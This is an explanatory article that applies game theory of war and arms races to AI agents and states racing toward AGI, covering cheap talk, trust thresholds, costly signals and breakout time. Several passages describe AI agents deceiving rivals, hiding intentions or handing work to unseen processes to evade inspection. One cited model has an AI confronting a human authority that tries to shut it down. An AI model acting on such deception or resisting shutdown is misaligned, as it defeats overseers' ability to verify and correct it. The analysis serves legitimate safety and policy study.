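# Whether AI agents can verify each other's intentions, and how failure could drive an arms race

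## What it means for one AI agent to verify another's intentions

Verifying an AI agent's intentions means getting evidence about what it will do that doesn't depend on taking its word. An AI agent here is a program that pursues a goal by acting on its own, such as by sending messages, spending money, or running other programs. When two agents work for parties with opposed interests, each has reason to care what the other will do and to doubt what the other says. If neither can resolve that doubt, both may arm for a fight that neither wants. Most of the theory about this problem comes from the study of war between states. Since at least 2008, writers on advanced AI have asked whether software agents would face the same problem.

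Suppose two agents, A and B, run the computer networks of two rival states. Each could spend a month building an intrusion tool that could seize control of the other's network, and each sends the other a message promising not to. Sending the message takes no effort and commits the sender to nothing (game theorists call this cheap talk), and B would send the same message even if it were building the tool at full speed. A could instead check the cryptographic signature on the message, or ask for proof of which program B's servers run. It could also monitor B's use of computing power for signs of the work, review B's record of past promises, or ask for a copy of B and see what the copy does when it gets a chance to strike. How much each of these checks helps depends on what A is trying to find out.

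### The next act, the commitment and the goal

The narrowest thing A could check is B's next act, in this case whether B will start work on the tool this week. That work takes machines, power and time. A may be able to see some of this, and it will soon learn whether it guessed right.

A commitment also covers future situations. If B promises never to build the tool, that promise must hold when B's owners panic, when A looks weak, and in situations neither side has thought of. Good behaviour in quiet times is weak evidence of how B would act then. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020), points out that where stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they mean to do later. A reader of the forum version, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, replied that the problem partly corrects itself, because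 if honesty at low stakes proves little, fewer deceptive agents will bother with it, and it then becomes better evidence. Even so, A would want evidence that something would stop B from breaking the promise or leave B worse off for breaking it.

B's goal lies behind both, but very different goals can lead to the same behaviour for a long time. B may hold back because it wants lasting peace, or because it wants to win and is still too weak to try. In a 2019 research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, Jesse Clifton doubts that advanced AI systems will have easily identifiable goals. He concludes that they would have to signal their goals through their actions, which leaves A relying on B's behaviour again.

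A does not always need the hardest of these. If B has a hostile goal but truly cannot build the tool, A is safe.

Knowing who is speaking settles none of the three. A valid signature shows that the message came from B, or from whoever holds B's key, but the sender can still lie. Knowing which software B runs tells A more, but the same program can act differently on different instructions. Theorists have shown that agents which can read each other's programs before acting can sometimes cooperate on that basis alone, a result called program equilibrium. Even then, a gap remains. The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda describes two robots that exchange source code and must each press a button, but nobody has verified that the program's output is what moves the robot's finger. Leskelä adds that an agent may have earlier started a process that is no longer part of it, so A could read every line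 of B's code and miss the tool because B handed the job to another machine last month.

### Why agents that both lose from conflict may still fight

Fighting wastes resources, so two agents that both expect to lose by it should be able to find a deal they both prefer. The political scientist Fearon (1995) illustrated this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* with two players who can either split $100 or fight over it. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, and both would do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. Fearon found two explanations that he thought held up for why rational players might still fail to agree on one of these splits.

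One cause of war is private information, something a player knows about itself that the other cannot observe, combined with a reason to misrepresent it. If each side feels certain of winning, war looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Each could tell the other what it knows, but each also gains by sounding stronger or more determined than it is. Fearon considers a case where one side may announce anything it likes before the other makes its demand. If the size of the demand depended on the announcement, every announcer, resolute or not, would choose whatever words brought the smallest demand, and the listener would learn nothing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister truthfully warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted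 "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

The other cause is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from an agreement, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to. This can happen even when neither side has secrets. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If the $100 game is changed so that whoever strikes first wins three times in four, a surprise attack is worth $55. Each side then needs at least $55 to keep the peace, but there is only $100 to divide. Repeated dealings do not help here, because a player who has been shot in the back cannot retaliate in the next round.

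Growing strength can do the same damage slowly. Fearon lets one side, A, become stronger after the first period and finds that B attacks at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning a war now and later, c is what war costs B, and δ is the weight B gives to the next period relative to this one. Put in some numbers. The stake is worth 1 per period, δ is 0.9 (so the whole future is worth 10), war costs B 1, and A's chances rise from 0.4 to 0.8. War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to B. If B waits, the best A can do is to give it everything in the first period. After that a stronger A will leave B only 0.1 per period, just enough to keep it from fighting, and the total comes to 1.9. So B attacks. It does so while understanding A's goal perfectly, and A would gladly promise moderation if the promise could hold.

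Verifying an agent's goal removes private information but can leave the commitment problem unsolved. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's causes to states racing towards superintelligent AI and judges the commitment problem more serious. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applies Fearon's causes to the AI systems themselves and adds another that no amount of openness can fix. Two agents may each commit to a demand before learning what the other has committed to, and the demands may be incompatible.

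### When trust is enough

Two standard games separate the situations in which A needs a binding promise from those in which it only needs to believe B.

| What the agents do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One arms, the other holds back | 5 to the one that arms, 0 to the other | 2 to the one that arms, 0 to the other |
| Both arm | 1 each | 1 each |

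In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by arming, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, arming yields 5 instead of 3, and if the other arms, it yields 1 instead of 0. Both therefore arm and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. If anything, trust strengthens the incentive to arm, because an agent gains 2 by arming if it is certain the other will hold back, but only 1 if it is certain the other will arm. To get 3 each, the agents need something that changes the payoffs or makes each one's restraint depend on the other's.

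The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare alone. It differs from the previous game only in the payoff for not holding back when the other agent does, which falls from 5 to 2. This makes restraint the best reply to restraint. An agent should therefore hold back whenever it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same, even if neither is bound to.

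Talking may not be enough to settle a stag hunt between strangers, though Fearon thought it would be for a pair of states. Even in the stag-hunt column, an agent that has decided to arm gets 2 if the other holds back and 1 if the other arms too, so it would promise restraint just as an agent that meant to hold back would. A also does not know which column describes B, and an agent with the prisoner's dilemma's payoffs has every reason to claim the stag hunt's.

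### Where the question came from

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling, an economist working on nuclear strategy, asked whether doubts of this kind could reinforce each other even between two fully rational players. I may fear an attack because you fear one from me, and you know that I do, so a small initial chance of attack could multiply. Whether rational players could fall into this is still disputed. Fearon cites later work in which Robert Powell argues that they could not.

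Discussion of how AI agents could verify each other's intentions developed on mailing lists and forums, where people often imagined that advanced systems would simply check each other's source code. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed that two AIs could instead build a third, which would pursue a weighted average of their goals, and hand all their assets over to it. Each would need to verify only the new system during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he suggested that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

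Clifton's agenda turned such speculation into a list of research problems, and Leskelä's taxonomy followed a year later. She sorts the ways in which AI systems might make commitments credible, and finds a serious drawback in each:

- Agents could read each other's workings, but trained systems may turn out as tangled as brains.
- They could jointly build an arbitrator, a far larger system that judges whether each agent means what it says. Running it might cost more than the deals are worth.
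- They could rely on chains of partial trust, in which A believes C because both know B. The links depend on accidents of design and history.
- An automatic device can carry out a simple promise or threat in plain view. It is too crude for most agreements.
- An agent could send a delegate with different incentives, if anyone can verify the delegate.
- Repeated dealings allow punishment, until the stakes are high enough to end the dealings.

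She does find an asymmetry that favours peace. A partner in a deal has reason to help with a check that takes a lot of resources, while the target of a threat has none to help prove the threat is real.

### Two hypotheses

The optimistic hypothesis is that software agents can verify each other far better than people or states can. Clifton suggests that AIs, unlike diplomats, could copy themselves and let their rivals inspect the copies until satisfied. Each side's copies could examine the other's and send back only the facts needed to strike a bargain, so an agent could prove its peaceful intentions without exposing a weak spot. To make a treaty binding, the agents could jointly build a successor designed to act according to it. An inspector might not need to understand the code it reads. One reader of Leskelä's forum post proposed that agents run each other in invented situations, including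 ones that offer a chance of betrayal, and observe what happens. Another expected that scrutinising a large neural network would be easier than hiding an intention in one, and that verifying a particular network might be enough if the agent had committed in advance to using it.

The pessimistic hypothesis is that AI agents will be worse at judging each other's intentions than people are. Leskelä thinks humans could well be better at establishing credibility than AI systems from separate training runs, because humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living with one another. Clifton notes that AIs also lack evolved signals such as visible anger. An agent's size alone may make it too hard to understand by inspection. Leskelä's example is a nematode with 302 neurons, whose behaviour researchers still mostly cannot derive from its wiring diagram. A commenter objected that the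 researchers don't know the strengths of the connections, which an AI inspecting a copy would. An agent can also change something in its surroundings before it opens itself to inspection, or alter itself afterwards. Clifton gives three reasons why the optimistic devices might fail: an agent that stops to make itself transparent may fall behind, AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another, and the only way to discover what a complex system would do may be simulation that takes a lot of computation.

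According to Leskelä, the disagreement is about whether it takes more resources to hide an intention very carefully or to detect the hiding. The answer may change over time. She describes a possible course in which early systems are bad at making credible commitments, despite great ability in other things, and later ones rebuild themselves to be readable. The dangerous period would then be the one in between, and progress through it may not be smooth. Clifton warns that making commitments somewhat more credible could embolden agents to threaten more often, and so increase the losses from conflict before it reduces them.

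## Models of mistrust: when arming is rational and what a signal can change

Whether a peaceful agent should arm depends on how likely it thinks the other agent is to hold back, and on how much it would lose if it is wrong. We can quantify this with a small game. Agents A and B run rival networks, and they choose simultaneously whether to hold back or to arm by building the intrusion tool. Each may be peaceful or aggressive, and each knows only its own type.

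| Outcome for the agent | Peaceful agent | Aggressive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It arms, the other holds back | 2 | 4 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the other arms | 0 | 0 |

The peaceful agent has the stag-hunt payoffs from the previous section. The aggressive agent ranks the outcomes as a player in a prisoner's dilemma does, but gets 4 instead of 5 for arming alone. The two types differ only in their payoff for arming when the other agent doesn't.

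### The trust threshold

Let p be the probability, as A sees it, that B will hold back. A peaceful A that holds back gets 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which is 3p on average. If it arms, it gets 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is at least as good when

3p ≥ 1 + p, which means p ≥ 1/2.

This lowest acceptable p is A's trust threshold. An aggressive A has no threshold, because it gets 1 more from arming than from holding back whatever it believes about B. Holding back gets it 3p, and arming gets it 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1.

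If every peaceful agent refrains from arming, p is the share of agents that are peaceful, and peace among them can survive even when almost half of all agents are aggressive. But if A expects B to arm regardless, p is 0 and a peaceful A arms too. Both outcomes are stable, and the payoffs don't determine which one two peaceful agents will reach.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes the same structure between a human authority and an advanced AI system. The human either trusts the system or tries to shut it down first. The outcome depends on the system's payoff from confronting a trusting human minus its payoff from cooperating. In the arming game, this difference is 2 − 3 = −1 for a peaceful agent and 4 − 3 = +1 for an aggressive one. Mutual trust is stable when the difference is negative, but when it is positive, the human foresees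 the attack and tries to shut the system down first.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Suppose that being caught unarmed is a disaster worth −3 instead of 0. A peaceful A's expected payoff from holding back is now 3p − 3(1 − p), or 6p − 3, which equals the 1 + p it expects from arming only when p reaches 4/5. A would now arm against a B that it thinks is 75% likely to hold back, although neither has become more hostile.

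### Offence, defence and spirals

The political scientist Robert Jervis used a stag hunt of this kind in 1978 to analyse the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. He argued that states cooperate more readily when being exploited does them little harm, exploiting others gains them little, peace benefits them greatly and a mutual build-up harms them. Each of these conditions concerns a payoff in the arming game, so we can easily see how far changing it shifts a peaceful agent's threshold.

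| Change to the peaceful agent's payoffs | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| Being caught unarmed falls from 0 to −3 | 4/5 |
| Being caught unarmed rises from 0 to 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Arming alone falls from 2 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Mutual restraint rises from 3 to 4 | 1/3 |
| Mutual arming falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1/3 |

Jervis traced the severity of the dilemma to two features of weapons and terrain, which *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises as the balance between offence and defence and how far an observer can tell the two apart. If an intruder can take over a whole network before its owner reacts, offence has the advantage, and the payoff for being caught unarmed is something like −3. If A keeps good backups and can cut off the infected machines, the same attack harms A far less, and A can reasonably trust B on weaker evidence.

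Being able to tell offence from defence also helps, because if B can see that A is only patching its own servers, A can make itself safer without frightening B. An aggressive A can't get its payoff of 4 by patching, so its choice of project is also some evidence of its type. But a search for flaws in widely used software looks much the same whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. The situation is worst when attack is easier than defence and preparations for the two look alike.

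None of this explains why two states would ever arm if each knows the other is peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström write in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that Jervis attributed the spiral partly to irrationality, meaning that leaders do not understand the process they are in. Andrew Kydd (1997) showed that uncertainty can cause the spiral without irrationality. In his model, states are either greedy or seek only security, and each side's early armaments give the other some evidence of which type it is.

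Suppose B thinks there is a 70% chance that A is peaceful. B also thinks that a peaceful A would arm out of fear 40% of the time, while an aggressive A would always arm. If B then sees A arm, the chance that A is peaceful falls to 0.7 × 0.4 divided by (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3), or about 48%. That is just below B's threshold of 1/2, so B arms as well. B's reasoning is correct, and it fully accounts for the possibility that A armed only out of fear.

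Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that trustworthy states can end up in conflict, as the spiral model holds, but that an observer who sees a conflict should still become more confident that the states in it are untrustworthy. He also thought that states which deeply mistrust each other can still come to cooperate if both are trustworthy, because they are willing to take reassuring steps that an aggressor would not.

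### How a small risk can make everyone arm

With only two types of agent, a few aggressors do little damage. If 5% of agents are aggressive, a peaceful agent has a 95% chance of meeting one that holds back, and it needs only a 50% chance to hold back itself. Schelling worried that reciprocal fear might make a small risk grow. His example was a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may want only to leave, but he may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder knows this.

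Baliga and Sjöström, two economists, found conditions under which this reasoning leads to an arms race. They require a spread of types between the peaceful and the aggressive, which the arming game has lacked so far. In a version with this spread, 5% of agents are still aggressive, and the other 95% differ in their payoff from arming alone, which is equally likely to take any value between 2 and 3. These 95% all prefer mutual peace. An agent that gets a from arming alone holds back if 3p ≥ ap + (1 − p), so its threshold for p is 1/(4 − a). An agent with a = 2 needs to be 50% sure that the other will hold back, while one with a = 2.95 needs to be 95% sure.

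Everyone knows these proportions, and each agent reasons as follows about a stranger.

| Step | Who arms at this step | Share of agents arming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aggressive agents | 5% |
| 2 | Also those that get more than 2.95 from arming alone, since only 95% can be trusted | 10% |
| 3 | Also those above 2.89, since only 90% can be trusted | 16% |
| 4 | Also those above 2.82 | 23% |
| 5 | Also those above 2.71 | 33% |
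| 6 | Also those above 2.52 | 51% |
| 7 | Everyone, since even the most peaceful agents need 50% | 100% |

Each agent can work through these steps of reasoning before it acts, so all of them arm at once, although 95% would have preferred peace. If the share of aggressors starts at 1%, all agents still arm, but the reasoning takes more steps.

A gap in the range of types would stop the chain. If the 95% got between 2 and 2.5 from arming alone, even the most nervous of them would need to be only two-thirds sure that the other would not arm, so the 5% who are aggressors would not lead any of them to arm. The chain continues only if there are enough agents at each level of nervousness to frighten those at the next.

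Baliga and Sjöström state this precisely for a slightly different game, in which agents differ in what arming costs them. They set mutual peace at 0. An agent that arms pays its own cost c, and gains a small advantage μ if the other has not armed. An agent caught unarmed loses d, which is more than arming costs anyone. Agents whose cost is below μ are committed aggressors, because arming pays for them whatever the other does. If F(c) is the share of agents with a cost of c or less, everyone arms whenever

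F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c.

To see why, suppose an agent with cost c expects every agent with a lower cost to arm. It loses d with probability F(c) if it holds back, and incurs c if it arms. The condition makes arming the better choice for each agent in turn, so mutual arming is the only equilibrium, however small μ is. The condition holds when costs are evenly spread and fails when agents with low costs are rare enough.

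In this model, at least, fully rational players fall into the spiral that Schelling described, but the result requires considerable uncertainty about payoffs. If each side already knows the other's payoffs to within a narrow range, the condition fails and peace is stable again.

The contagion also needs doubt on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström point out that it cannot start if one player's preferences are common knowledge. Suppose A could prove to B that it gets only 2 from arming alone. Every B except an aggressive one would hold back if it were sure that A would. A therefore has a 95% chance that B will hold back, well above the 50% it needs, so A holds back too, and B knows this. Proof of just one agent's goals could therefore stop the contagion for both.

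### What talk can do

The agents could much more easily tell each other that they are peaceful, but A's message would give B no reason to change its estimate. As the previous section explained, an aggressive A would send the same message as a peaceful one.

Robert Aumann, a game theorist, argued in 1990 that talk could fail even between agents that each know the other is peaceful, because an agent that had decided to arm out of nervousness would still promise restraint. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted that this argument had force but still expected talk to help the stag hunters. They call a promise self-committing if the sender does best by keeping it once the listener believes it. A peaceful agent's promise to hold back meets this condition, because the agent gets 3 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. The promise does not meet their stricter condition, self-signalling,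 because the sender would like the listener to believe it even when it is false.

Which test matters depends on when A decides. If A has already started on the tool before sending its promise, Aumann's objection applies in full. If A sends the promise first and decides afterwards, a promise that B believes gives a peaceful A good reason to hold back. The reply doesn't cover aggressive agents, which get 3 for keeping the promise and 4 for breaking it. How often language-model agents break their promises has to be measured in experiments.

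Baliga and Sjöström found a way for talk to work even when aggressive agents exist and would otherwise set off a race. The obvious scheme, in which tougher agents announce themselves as hawks and gentler ones as doves, collapses. A hawkish message would make the listener arm, so the tough agents would switch to claiming to be doves. In the scheme that does hold together, the toughest and the gentlest agents say the same thing, and only those in the middle speak differently:

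- "Normal" agents, for whom arming is expensive, say they are doves. They hold back if the other says so too.
- "Very tough" agents also say they are doves, and then arm.
- "Fairly tough" agents say they are hawks. Two of them hold back when they meet. When a hawk meets a dove, both arm.

Each type of agent has a reason to stick to its message. Very tough agents pose as doves to have the best chance of catching a normal agent unarmed. Normal agents don't call themselves hawks because that would only get them into more races. Fairly tough agents do call themselves hawks because they care most about matching the other side, and doing so lets them know exactly what the other side will do.

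A normal agent that hears a dovish message may still be facing a very tough agent, but not one just tougher than itself, because those agents have identified themselves as hawks. This breaks the chain of fear, since their nervousness would have spread to the normal agent. As committed aggressors become rarer, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

The aggressors have to be very rare, as a worked case shows. Suppose agents' costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss from being caught unarmed is 1.2, and the advantage of arming alone is about 0.0006. Six agents in 10,000 are committed aggressors, and without talk everyone arms. With talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give about 94% normal agents, 5% very tough and 1% fairly tough. Both sides hold back in 88% of meetings. Most of the remaining 12% involve at least one very tough agent, and very tough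 agents are about eighty times as common as committed aggressors.

The scheme also depends on some agents hardly minding an arms race. A fairly tough agent that calls itself a hawk will usually meet a dove and end up in a race, which it accepts because arming is so small a burden to it. In this section's arming game, a race leaves every agent with a payoff of 1 instead of 3. If nearly everyone else were a peaceful dove, no agent would give up a payoff of nearly 3 to call itself a hawk, and the scheme would fail.

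Baliga and Sjöström give a historical example of each of the three kinds of talk. They describe Britain's attempt to avoid a naval race with Germany in 1912 as sincere dovishness that failed because of Germany's response. Their insincere dove is Hitler, who signed an agreement in 1935 limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's. Their hawk is Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviet Union and later concluded arms agreements with it. These cases illustrate the strategies but don't test the theory, since almost any negotiator would fit one of the three.

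Hostile words may also carry information because they provoke a reaction. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can give in, stand firm, arm, look for allies or strike first. It finds that costless statements can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions in such crises. A threat that may set off an arms build-up is risky to make, so a listener has some reason to take it seriously. Peaceful agents most need others to believe their reassurances, but reassurances carry no such risk, so listeners don't have the same reason to believe them.

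There are also problems that no message can fix. In Schelling's own formal model, each side fears that the other will attack by mistake after a false alarm. Baliga and Sjöström note that talk cannot fix a faulty warning system. Talk also doesn't help if striking first brings a large enough advantage, because even agents with no hostility toward each other then face a prisoner's dilemma.

### Signals an aggressor would not copy

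If words are too easy to say to be convincing, A might make a sacrifice instead. Suppose A knows B is peaceful, but B thinks there is only a 40% chance that A is. That is below B's threshold, so B will arm. A will arm too, whether or not it is peaceful, and get a payoff of 1.

Now suppose A can give up some of its payoff to send a signal that would persuade B to hold back. A peaceful A would then hold back too and get 3, a gain of 2, so it would give up as much as 2 to send the signal. An aggressive A would arm against an unarmed B and get 4, a gain of 3, so it would give up as much as 3. An aggressive A would therefore send any signal that a peaceful A would send. If the signal requires giving up 1.5, both types send it and B's estimate stays at 40%. If it requires 2.5, only an aggressive A sends it, so B should treat the signal as a warning.

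Burning money or computing time therefore reassures nobody, because both types lose the same amount and the aggressor has more to gain. A reassuring signal has to take more from the aggressor than from the peaceful agent. In this game, sending it must reduce a peaceful A's payoff by no more than 2 and an aggressive A's by more than 3.

Much of the theory of costly signals is about convincing a rival that one will fight, rather than reassuring it. Slantchev (2004) points out that mobilising an army both sinks a cost, which the state pays whatever happens, and ties the state's hands, because a better chance of winning a war makes backing down less attractive. An agent that wants to reassure its rival should instead tie its hands by making itself less able to profit from an attack.

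Suppose A knows of a flaw in the software that B's network runs on, and B will repair it if A reveals it. By revealing it, a peaceful A loses perhaps 0.5, the flaw's value as insurance, while an aggressive A loses the chance of getting 4. If the flaw would also have given an aggressive A access to other networks, worth another 3 to it, revealing the flaw would leave it with 3 − 0.5 − 3 = −0.5. It would rather keep the secret and get 1 when both arm. In that case only a peaceful A would reveal the flaw, so B can trust an A that does.

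An aggressor with no other victims in mind would also reveal the flaw, because it would get 2.5 from peace but only 1 from a race. The disclosure would not signal A's goal to B, but it would still work as a commitment that keeps B safe, because A could no longer gain by attacking.

The acts open to an AI agent differ a good deal in how well they fit this pattern:

- **Deleting the tool.** This would cost an aggressor dearly if the tool were unique. Software is easy to copy, so B would have to rule out a second copy somewhere else.
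- **Revealing flaws.** B can check that a flaw is real and repair it. It cannot easily check that A has revealed all the flaws it knows.
- **Giving up hardware.** A cannot copy a data centre. Handing over machines that an attack would need comes closer to scrapping a missile, provided that A cannot rent others.
- **Leaving a deposit.** A could leave something of value with a third party and lose it if it arms. An aggressive A always gains exactly 1 by arming, so a deposit worth more than 1 would be enough to make it hold back. Someone has to notice that A has armed.
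- **Opening itself to inspection.** The main cost to an aggressor is discovery. A peaceful agent has less to hide, but it may expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

In arms control, inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms treaties to this problem, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) discuss their work in *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman also separate commitment from verification. Commitment changes a player's payoffs, as the deposit does, while verification lets each player see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. They doubt that any commitment could be strong enough when a state believes its survival is at stake, so they put their hopes in verification.

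### Is the race for advanced AI a game of trust?

Verification alone could stop the race for advanced AI if the competitors are in a stag hunt (also known as a trust dilemma), but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, built a model that allows for both. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development of AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that develops it first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as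 losing control of the system.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it brings on the cost c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a game of trust if c is the larger. If the other country is already accelerating, the cost has arrived anyway and the only sensible reply is to accelerate too.

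Suppose winning is worth A = 10, losing is worth B = 2, and a careful country has an x = 25% chance against an accelerating one. Accelerating alone is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2, before subtracting the shared cost, c. If c is 1, both countries race. If c is 4, a country should hold back whenever it thinks the other is at least 2/4, or 50%, likely to do the same. This threshold falls to 10% if c is 20 and rises to 80% if c is 2.5. The RAND model thus contains the arming game, with a trust threshold of (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

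Restraint can survive in worse conditions if the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In a second version of the model, each country also earns a return on ordinary AI progress before AGI arrives. Suppose that accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1 at the moment of arrival, so that a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, restraint holds as long as careful development earns more than 1/9 extra in each round before then. At 50% per round, it has to earn more than 1 extra.

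Katzke and Futerman argue that, on the racers' own assumptions, a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) is a game of trust. A system powerful enough to defeat any army would tempt rivals to attack before it was finished. It would also be deadly if its makers lost control of it, and would give whoever ran it enormous power at home. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. It should then hold back even if it thinks its rival is only about 11% likely to do the same. They therefore think even quite poor verification could be enough.

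Another example in the same paper points the other way. In it, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It fears the two outcomes equally, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. Including the dangers of war and of concentrated power, which the example leaves out, would lower that figure. But the gap between 11% and 90% shows how much the case for imperfect verification depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

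*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gets from one game to the other by changing the payoffs in three steps. It starts with the race as its supporters see it, where racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and lone restraint 0. The first step lowers the mutual race to 1 because haste multiplies the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. This produces exactly the aggressive agent of the arming game. The second step lowers racing alone to 3, since a leader may not be able to dominate rivals who can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. A state would still need to be certain of the other's restraint before it could rationally hold back. The third step raises mutual restraint to 5, for the benefits of cooperation and perhaps deterrence, and the required probability of the other's restraint drops to 1/3.

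The argument depends on its last step, which is also the most open to challenge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to be worthwhile partly because states can verify and enforce agreements. If those benefits depend on verification that does not yet exist, states may still face the earlier payoffs. The two philosophers ask readers to attend only to the order of the payoffs, which is enough to identify the game but not to show how much trust it requires.

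They also argue, independently of the table, that a state's own behaviour affects how likely its rival is to race, so a government that treats the race as inevitable may help to start it. In 2025 they judged that states were not yet racing in earnest, citing modest government investment and the free movement of researchers between countries.

The more recent *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which Dung also co-wrote, drops the assumption of equal competitors. It models one state as ahead and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they think it less bad and are nearly level. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on trust in some cases, while in others the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In the latter cases, reassuring the laggard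 achieves nothing, because it races precisely when it expects the leader to pause.

Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more realistic because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. They cite open letters from scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. Their model, however, depends on how the governments choosing whether to race estimate the danger, which letters and polls don't measure directly.

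Governments may also differ in those estimates. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which they list as a limitation of their work. If one government puts c at 4 and the other at 1, the first is playing a game of trust and the second a prisoner's dilemma. The second government may not want any conflict, but it counts as an aggressive agent in the arming game, and its rival cannot see its estimate.

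## Models of timing: when escalation is faster than verification

In the arming game, both agents choose once and at the same moment, so no check can arrive too late. Agreements last for months or years, and the side that keeps one needs time to notice a breach and more time to do something about it. Meanwhile the cheater is working towards an advantage that the other can no longer answer. The time it needs for this is its breakout time. An agreement protects the side that keeps it only if

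time to detect a breach + time to respond < breakout time.

This example uses invented numbers. A and B have agreed to stop improving their intrusion tools, but A secretly continues. A's capability doubles every D days while B's stays the same, and a fourfold lead is enough to win, so breakout takes 2D days. B needs 40 days to notice the breach and another 50 to respond, for a total of 90.

| A's doubling time (D) | Breakout time | A's lead after 90 days | Does the agreement protect B? |
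|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 240 days | 1.7 times | Yes |
| 60 days | 120 days | 2.8 times | Yes |
| 45 days | 90 days | 4 times | No, B is just too late |
| 30 days | 60 days | 8 times | No |

B's inspectors are equally good in every row. All that changes is how much A can do before they finish.

The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. B might be able to resume its own work on the day it noticed the breach, rather than stand still for the full 90 days. If it then improved as fast as A, A's lead would stop growing at about 2.5 times even with D at 30, and the agreement would hold. But if A was hiding a tool 2.5 times as good as B's when it signed, it would need only 81 days to reach a fourfold lead with D at 120, so the agreement would fail in the row where it looked safest.

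Detection also depends on chance. Suppose B's checks have a 2% chance of exposing the breach on any given day. B still needs 50 days to respond, so if D is 120, it has 190 days to notice the breach and will almost certainly do so. If D is 30, it has 10 days and an 18% chance of noticing.

Faster detection would help, and some researchers hope to build it into AI hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if verification works almost in real time, a cheater could win only by a decisive action it can complete very quickly, perhaps in hours. That assumes the response is quick too. If B learned of the breach at once but took 50 days to act, the agreement would fail for any D of 25 days or less.

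### Agreements that wear out

Breakout time can shrink even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI research between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower broke the pause on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch the leader. This is longer than the original lead because most of the follower's progress comes from copying, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A follower that waits a year before cheating needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to find a breach would therefore catch it in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

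Gan also asks how much checking the countries would pay for. In the worked example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1 if both race, which is what happens when a cheater is caught in time. Cheating therefore has no advantage once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or 32%. At that low threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

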